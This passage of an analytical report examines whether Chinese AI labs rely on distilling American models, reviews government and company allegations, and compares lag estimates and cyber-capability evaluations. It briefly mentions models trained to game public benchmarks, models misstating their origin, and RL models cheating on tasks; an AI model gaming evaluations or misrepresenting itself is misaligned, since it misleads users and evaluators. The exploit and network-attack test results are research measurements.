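$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

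Customers of American AI companies can't train this way because the companies don't provide the necessary probabilities, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Customers see only the token $y$ that the teacher chose, so they train the student with the usual pretraining penalty, $-\log p_S(y)$. Suppose that partway through a proof, the teacher gives three possible next steps the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the original method, the student learns from all three numbers. A written answer contains only one of the steps, so the student would need many answers to the same question to learn the proportions. Averaged over enough answers, the two penalties are equal, so training on text works but takes more data.

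Developers can use another model's outputs at several stages of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four uses:

- writing new training questions and tasks;
- producing worked solutions for the student to imitate;
- removing errors and duplicates from existing data;
- grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Grading by a capable model is most valuable where simple rules fail, such as in judging whether a large program still does everything it did before someone rewrote it in another language.

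Distillation can't copy a model wholesale and works only as part of a longer training process, as Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. How much a model gains from it depends partly on what the model can already do. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Meta model with 3 billion weights on reasoning written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 percent, so nearly all the gain came from the written reasoning steps. The steps helped much less on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 12 to 16 percent with them and 11 percent without.

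The researchers also found that a student model trained on summaries of the reasoning learned less than one trained on the full text, but still learned something. Many American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, and this result suggests that competitors can still learn from those models, though less than if the full reasoning were visible.

Distillation can also make a model less efficient. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), the distilled models wrote at length, like their teachers, without learning what made the length useful. They needed about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from. The strongest teacher is also not always the best one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between student and solution, and measures the mismatch by giving the student part of a correct solution and counting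 how often it can finish.

### The allegations

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek soon after R1 came out in January 2025. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax of breaching its terms in more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The token estimates below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

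| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Multi-step tasks with software tools, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Programming and use of software tools |

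MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model, but the other two labs' shares could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the Allen Institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens.

"Negligible" may be too strong, because Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model, and the upper estimate for DeepSeek's exchanges is close to that. But DeepSeek split the exchanges among several purposes, and Lambert suspects they came from a small team running an experiment. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so the true totals may be higher.

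Anthropic also wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It published counts of exchanges but no measurement of their effect. The company campaigns for strict export controls, and it used this claim to argue that the labs' progress does not show that the controls are failing.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). Kratsios conceded that distilled models don't fully reproduce the originals, though they can match them on selected benchmarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

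Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Moonshot had claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

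Lambert doubts that this mattered much. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect as a teacher for K3, and would be too expensive to use as a grader throughout reinforcement learning. The timing argument is strongest for pretraining, which takes months. Fine-tuning comes later and takes less time, so Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers there without those answers accounting for much of K3's ability.

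On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. AI models. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also repeated the charge about Fable 5 and K3, and listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used.

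According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, DeepSeek's alleged distillation campaigns began in late 2024, Moonshot's in mid-2025 and Alibaba's in late 2025. By then, Moonshot had already published Kimi k1.5 and its improvements to Muon, and Alibaba had published GSPO and released Qwen3-Next. The alleged campaigns therefore can't account for that work, although the companies may have used American outputs earlier undetected. DeepSeek's dates do overlap with V3 and R1. But the agencies' list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled includes Grok 4, which the American company xAI released six months after R1, so the list must partly concern later DeepSeek models.

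### The replies

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Earlier, during *Nature*'s review of its paper, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Beijing gave its fullest answer on 27 July in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the charges lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that Washington was ignoring how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models.

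At least one American lab has trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A Chinese lab that trained on OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs would be doing the same thing technically, but the cases differ legally. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights and Thinking Machines had a lawful way to use them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

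Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitment.

Some Chinese models have also misstated their origin. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 identified OpenAI as its creator. Lambert regards such answers as a by-product of fine-tuning on American models' reasoning. They are weaker evidence of deliberate collection of those models' outputs than they seem, because a lab that downloads the web also gets a great deal of text generated with ChatGPT and Claude.

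### How large the effect is

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The percentages are those in Epoch AI's comparison.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
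| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning alone, and it reached only 47 percent, so distillation worked far better. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four choices per question, where guessing would score 25 percent.

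These conditions were close to ideal because DeepSeek owned the teacher model, could read all of its reasoning and could generate as many answers as it wanted. A lab that learns from Claude or GPT has none of these advantages. Still, a student model can eventually surpass its teacher. Lambert believes that one version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

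Epoch AI used the R1 results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The answer depends heavily on the test. To reach the students' GPQA scores by pretraining alone would take several times more compute, and to reach their MATH scores would take orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence that covers a wider range of skills:

- Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so its share of the gain is at most sixfold.
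- OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI thinks have several times fewer weights than the models behind them, do almost as well in direct comparisons. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation lets a lab get several times as much out of its compute, but not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. If the gain were threefold, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had three-tenths. A threefold gain would be larger than that from any single method in the labs' papers with comparable evidence. Muon, for example, roughly halves the compute needed. But the estimate combines savings in weights with savings in data, and Epoch AI admits that neither converts neatly into compute.

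### What insiders and outside experts believe

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), shows that distillation is common. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

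A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to a team with few chips because it pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. The documents show how widespread distillation is, but academic projects and small models show little about what it adds to a flagship model.

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official may have seen classified evidence and the other two may have seen the developers' work firsthand, but all three are anonymous and each side has an interest in its answer.

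Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that she saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the primary reason they are so close behind. She thought several other causes, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important. She also said that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

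CNAS argues that distillation plays a larger role. It reasons that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and understand the technology, so investing in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not pay off. CNAS adds that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data, which suggests that its labs get such data from American models instead. The first point shows only that distillation is worth its cost, and because collecting answers is cheap compared with buying chips, even a modest benefit would justify it.

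*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, answers the second. It argues that American labs pay human experts large sums to write out solutions, while Chinese labs take similar material from models because it is much cheaper. China has plenty of experts, it says, and could build the same industry if it had to. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the researcher has experience with the technique and some reason to defend it.

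### Tests that could separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would be to train a Chinese flagship model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without. CNAS points out that no outsider has the base model, the private data or the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. The available evidence is therefore indirect.

Held-out benchmarks are one way to estimate how much distillation contributes. If a lab has trained its model on a teacher's answers to familiar kinds of questions, the model should do worse on questions that its makers have never seen. Some critics already suspect that Kimi K3 was trained to do well on public tests, or "benchmaxxed", according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot has acknowledged a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the best American models. CNAS finds that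 Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

Distillation could explain why Chinese models do better in programming and science than on puzzles, since those skills may be easier to extract. But as CNAS acknowledges, the pattern fits equally well with labs putting scarce resources into useful skills and neglecting puzzles. R1's near match with o1 on an AIME exam published after its training is also ambiguous, because a model that had learned sound reasoning through distillation could also solve new problems of a familiar type.

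Skills that the teacher model withholds are a better test of how much a lab relies on distillation. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a competitor can't collect many good answers on the subject. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent with their safeguards off. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers and so missed what Claude refuses to provide.

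But exploit writing is very difficult, and K3 may be weaker at the hardest programming tasks in general. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to compare K3's gap on exploit writing with its gap on equally hard tasks that American models do help with. K3 also solved parts of the exploit tasks even though good examples from Claude were scarce, which is some evidence of independent ability.

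Methods that other people reproduce are the best evidence that the labs have technical skill. Training on another model's answers can improve a model, but it can't explain why Muon works in NVIDIA's software or why researchers elsewhere could rebuild R1's training without OpenAI's data. But this evidence doesn't show how much of a flagship model's score comes from those methods. On most tests, better training data apparently improved Moonshot's small models more than Muon did, and distillation is one way to get such data.

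Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder to copy, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. GRPO relies on probabilities from the model's own recent versions, so an answer from Claude doesn't fit the calculation. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability, and thinks the Chinese labs' published research shows they have excellent software for it. The Zyphra researcher adds that the real difficulties are building varied tasks, grading them reliably and stopping the model from cheating, which each lab has to solve for itself.

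Distillation can still make reinforcement learning much cheaper to start. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1.6 percent, so nearly all its attempts would be wasted. If training on a few borrowed solutions raised the success rate to one in twenty, that chance would be 56 percent. A lab without a teacher model can have its own model generate many answers, then train it on the correct ones, but it would need about 1,000 attempts for each correct answer instead of 20. Outputs from American models would therefore be most useful to a lab that already knew how to do reinforcement learning but lacked the compute to start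 without borrowed solutions.

The most informative test of how much distillation contributes would be for the labs to lose all access to American models. Kratsios expects abilities built on distillation to be fragile as American companies get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some labs, worst for independents such as Moonshot and milder for large companies with their own data. Even if the blocking succeeded, the labs could still distill from one another's open models. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning models have often found a smaller, less obvious teacher model more useful than the strongest one available.

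## How many months behind the frontier the labs are

Analysts use models' scores to estimate how far the Chinese labs trail the frontier, and both good engineering and distillation raise those scores. They usually express the gap as a lag, the time a follower takes to match what a frontier model could already do. Estimates for models released in 2026 range from just over one month to eight months.

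### From scores to months

Analysts measure a lag by placing many models on one scale of capability and finding when the frontier first reached the trailing model's score. If a Chinese model released in April matches a score that the best American model first reached the previous August, it is eight months behind.

The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), builds its scale with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

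$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI's software estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

Under this formula, the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability in points, with 400 points for a tenfold change in odds. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the ratio is

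$$10^{(1260-800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

V4's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times lower than GPT-5.5's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, V4 should still succeed 88 percent of the time, but on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 should succeed only about 7 percent of the time. Easy tests therefore make the two models look much more alike than hard ones do. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio of the models' odds between roughly 11 and 18.

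CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in those eight months.

### The estimates

Epoch AI uses a similar statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. CAISI applied its own method to a later Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights were published. Shortly after Kimi K3 launched, the commentator scaling01 placed it on two indexes.

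| Source and date | Follower | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese model on each day since 2023 | ECI; scores within 1 point count as equal | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | ECI; statistical ties count as equal | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Tests in five fields, some of them private | 8 months |
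| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Tests in four fields, one of them private | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| scaling01, summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 130 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3 | Same | 95 days |
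| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Same | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The longest lag Epoch AI found was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first surpassed it in May 2024.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. Raschka measures it on release day, when it is shortest, while Epoch AI averages over every day, including the long waits between releases. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's rose from 64 to 93 days in a month. The estimate also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counted from the launch, its lag was 52 days instead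 of 64.

Analysts also need a rule for scores that fall between two frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, which is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if analysts match Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5 and five months if they match it to Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI handles uncertainty in the scores by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts a follower as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them, which is a generous rule. If Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, its four months would become six. A third calculation from the same scores gives a longer lag still. The average difference in early 2026 was 8 points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. At that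 speed, 8 points take

$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

The comparison between open-weight and proprietary models also differs slightly from the one between China and the United States. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, so an American company helped keep the open-weight lag short then. By December 2026, Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

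The largest differences come from the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor ranked fourth in October with a score of 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But scaling01 points out that 58 percent of the index's weight goes to short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools. He regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. On ECI, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March.

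DeepSeek-R1's lag depends heavily on which OpenAI model it is compared with. Raschka's figure of 130 days is measured from o1-preview. But on mathematics R1 matched the December version of o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December, 34 days before R1.

Ratings by human voters make the gap look smallest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. If the points work as they do in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. The Stanford report concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). However, voters prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about as often, although the two are 4.4 points apart on ECI, which is nearly four months of progress at the frontier.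 Most people's questions are probably too easy to reveal the difference.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

SemiAnalysis rejects the idea of one continuous scale, arguing that every benchmark belongs to a period and that developers lose interest in it once models have mastered it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests each era's models on that era's benchmarks. It finds that the gap widens each time a frontier lab makes an advance, then closes as others work out how the lab did it. In each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous era.

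This is good evidence that labs now recognise and copy a new kind of advance faster. But it rests on only three data points, one for each era, and the firm chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the best current one, because the best models have improved by then. Epoch AI's averages, which track the current frontier, do not show the lag shrinking. Open-weight models were three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026.

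### Scores on private tests

DeepSeek's own report makes V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found V4 to be eight months behind, using tests it had committed to before seeing the scores. Two of the tests were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and the other was a restricted part of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2.

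The table combines results from CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Private | 46 | – | 79 |
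| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32 | 39 | 71 |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. The percentages understate how far apart two models can be on a single task, because every test includes some tasks that both models almost always solve and some that neither can solve.

GLM-5.2 has the same weakness. Z.ai placed its programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6 and 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

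CAISI's results can't fully show whether the Chinese labs train for the public tests, which Epoch AI thinks plausible for open-weight developers in general, because the secret tests in CAISI's set also tend to be harder. The hacking challenges are public, yet both Chinese models did badly on them. Models already score near the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so even a much better model could gain only a few points there. The tests with large gaps are harder, and most of them require long work with software tools. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with PortBench comes closest to separating secrecy from difficulty, since both test software engineering, and there the gap to GPT-5.5 widens from about 7 points to more than 30.

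CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so its results deserve some scrutiny. Its methods are fairly reassuring, because it ran both models on its own servers with the makers' recommended settings and reproduced their published GPQA scores to rule out setup mistakes. However, it capped the amount of text models could process on longer tasks, which may have hurt models that need more words to reach an answer.

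An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a similar profile when CAISI tested it in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. It beat GPT-5 on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, 93.1 to 91.8, and nearly matched it on MMLU-Pro, 89.3 to 89.8. On the hacking test Cybench it scored 40.0, behind GPT-5's 73.5 and even the 46.9 of Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Moonshot had therefore caught up in mathematics while it was still more than five months behind in hacking. Distillation is one possible reason for such uneven scores.

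### Kimi K3 and hacking

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier in carrying out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not gain it on any.

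In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished in six and seven.

These large gaps in ability may not mean a long lag. Kimi K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI had judged similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It did worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, from April, which had scored 41 percent in CAISI's previous round. That would put Kimi K3's level between February and April, three to five months before its launch. The estimate is rough, because Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone and GLM-5.2's result moved from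 21 to 24 percent between the two rounds. Still, it suggests that Kimi K3 looked so weak mainly because American models had improved very quickly since the spring.

### Models the American labs hold back

All of these lags count from the day an American company releases a model, which the company may have had for months. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates its ECI score at 161. The first public model at about that level, Fable 5, scored 160 and came out on 9 June. A lag that counts from Fable 5's release leaves out those 105 days. The omission could be smaller, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described.

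Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing, which could add about a month to the real gap. The date when a company's own staff can first use a model matters more than its launch date for judging which country first has a dangerous ability. The public release date is often more useful for studying absorption, because outsiders can't learn from a model's answers before they have access to it.

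By extending the Chinese trend on ECI, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached that level sooner. On the Progress Index, it had passed Fable 5 by November 2026, seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. But Moonshot's models have generally done better on that index than on ECI, where Kimi K3 looked weaker.

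### One lag, several causes

A steady lag means the Chinese labs are improving about as fast as the leaders. They have kept up this pace since 2023, while the frontier moved from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models and then to agents. A lab that had copied one generation of models and learned little from it would have fallen further behind with each change. The labs must have kept taking in something new, which could have been methods, answers from American models, or both.

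The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

Converting a lag into a judgement about a lab's skill requires knowing its compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that scores depend only on effective compute and that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold each year. A follower seven months behind then has

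$$10^{7/12} \approx 3.8$$

times less of it. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, something must be making each chip 2.6 times as productive as the leader's. Better methods could do that. So could distillation, since Epoch AI's guess that it lets a lab get several times as much out of its compute would cover the whole factor. If the follower secretly had a quarter of the leader's chips, through rented or smuggled hardware, it would need almost no advantage at all.

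## What a stolen algorithmic insight would add

Good methods may already let DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot get more out of each chip than their American rivals do, and stolen methods could increase that advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the value of a theft depends heavily on what the recipient can already do, but they don't estimate the value of any particular theft. The Chinese labs' record shows which of the friction argument's conditions they meet. The time DeepSeek took to match o1 is a starting point for a rough estimate of what they would gain from theft.

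### What a thief would get

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both ideas and the know-how to carry them out as algorithmic insights, at every stage from pretraining to running the finished model. They exclude weights, raw data and public knowledge. How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it for their work, what form it takes, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Its value to a thief also depends on whether it works with other models and chips, and how soon rivals will discover it themselves or replace it with something better.

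Two of DeepSeek's methods, both now public, show that insights differ in how easy they are to steal and how useful they are to another company. The limit of 10 that DeepSeek used in GRPO's clipping rule is a single number that any employee could have remembered, but outsiders couldn't have worked it out from R1's answers. It also doesn't depend on a particular chip. DualPipe, which lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, is a large piece of software that DeepSeek designed around its slow network. It would have been harder to steal, and less useful to a company with faster links. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise see no strong connection between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

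The study drew on consultations with 20 experts, partly through a workshop in May 2025. They thought attackers at every skill level could feasibly get insights through people, for example by recruiting an employee or listening to a careless one. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge among teams so that few people have all of it.

The study illustrates this with an invented company whose data team needs to know something about a secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and a thief needs access to only one of their accounts. At the third of the study's five security levels, the data team gets a short summary of how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, so a thief who broke into the team's computers would find only that summary. Good security therefore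 makes theft harder and leaves the thief with fragments, which are useful only to people who can supply the rest.

### Whether the labs have the tacit knowledge

Gilli and Gilli argue that imitators fail when they lack tacit knowledge and the people who hold it. If DeepSeek had got its know-how by hiring from American AI companies, it might struggle with a method whose inventors it couldn't hire. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined where DeepSeek's researchers came from. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025, and found career histories for 201.

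| Institutions in the author's career | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in China | 197 | 98% |
| Only Chinese ones | 111 | 55% |
| At least one in the United States | 49 | 24% |
| – US stay of one year | 31 | 15% |
| – US stay of two to four years | 9 | 4% |
| – US stay of five years or more | 9 | 4% |

The 49 people with American experience had been at 65 institutions, and no more than three of them had been at the same one. So DeepSeek can't have depended on a group of researchers who left one American company together.

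DeepSeek's researchers were also more experienced than press reports suggested. The median author had 249 citations, against 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 safety report. OpenAI's average was about four times as high as DeepSeek's because it had more very highly cited researchers. DeepSeek's median h-index was slightly higher, at 7 against 6. A researcher's h-index is the largest number $h$ for which they have $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. Thirty-one people worked on all five DeepSeek papers, which matters because researchers take tacit knowledge with them when they leave.

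These figures are approximate. The study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged the records of people with the same name. Such mistakes would add foreign employers and extra citations, so the share who trained only in China may be higher than 55 percent. The authors also include people who weren't researchers, such as about 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff on DeepSeek-V3's list.

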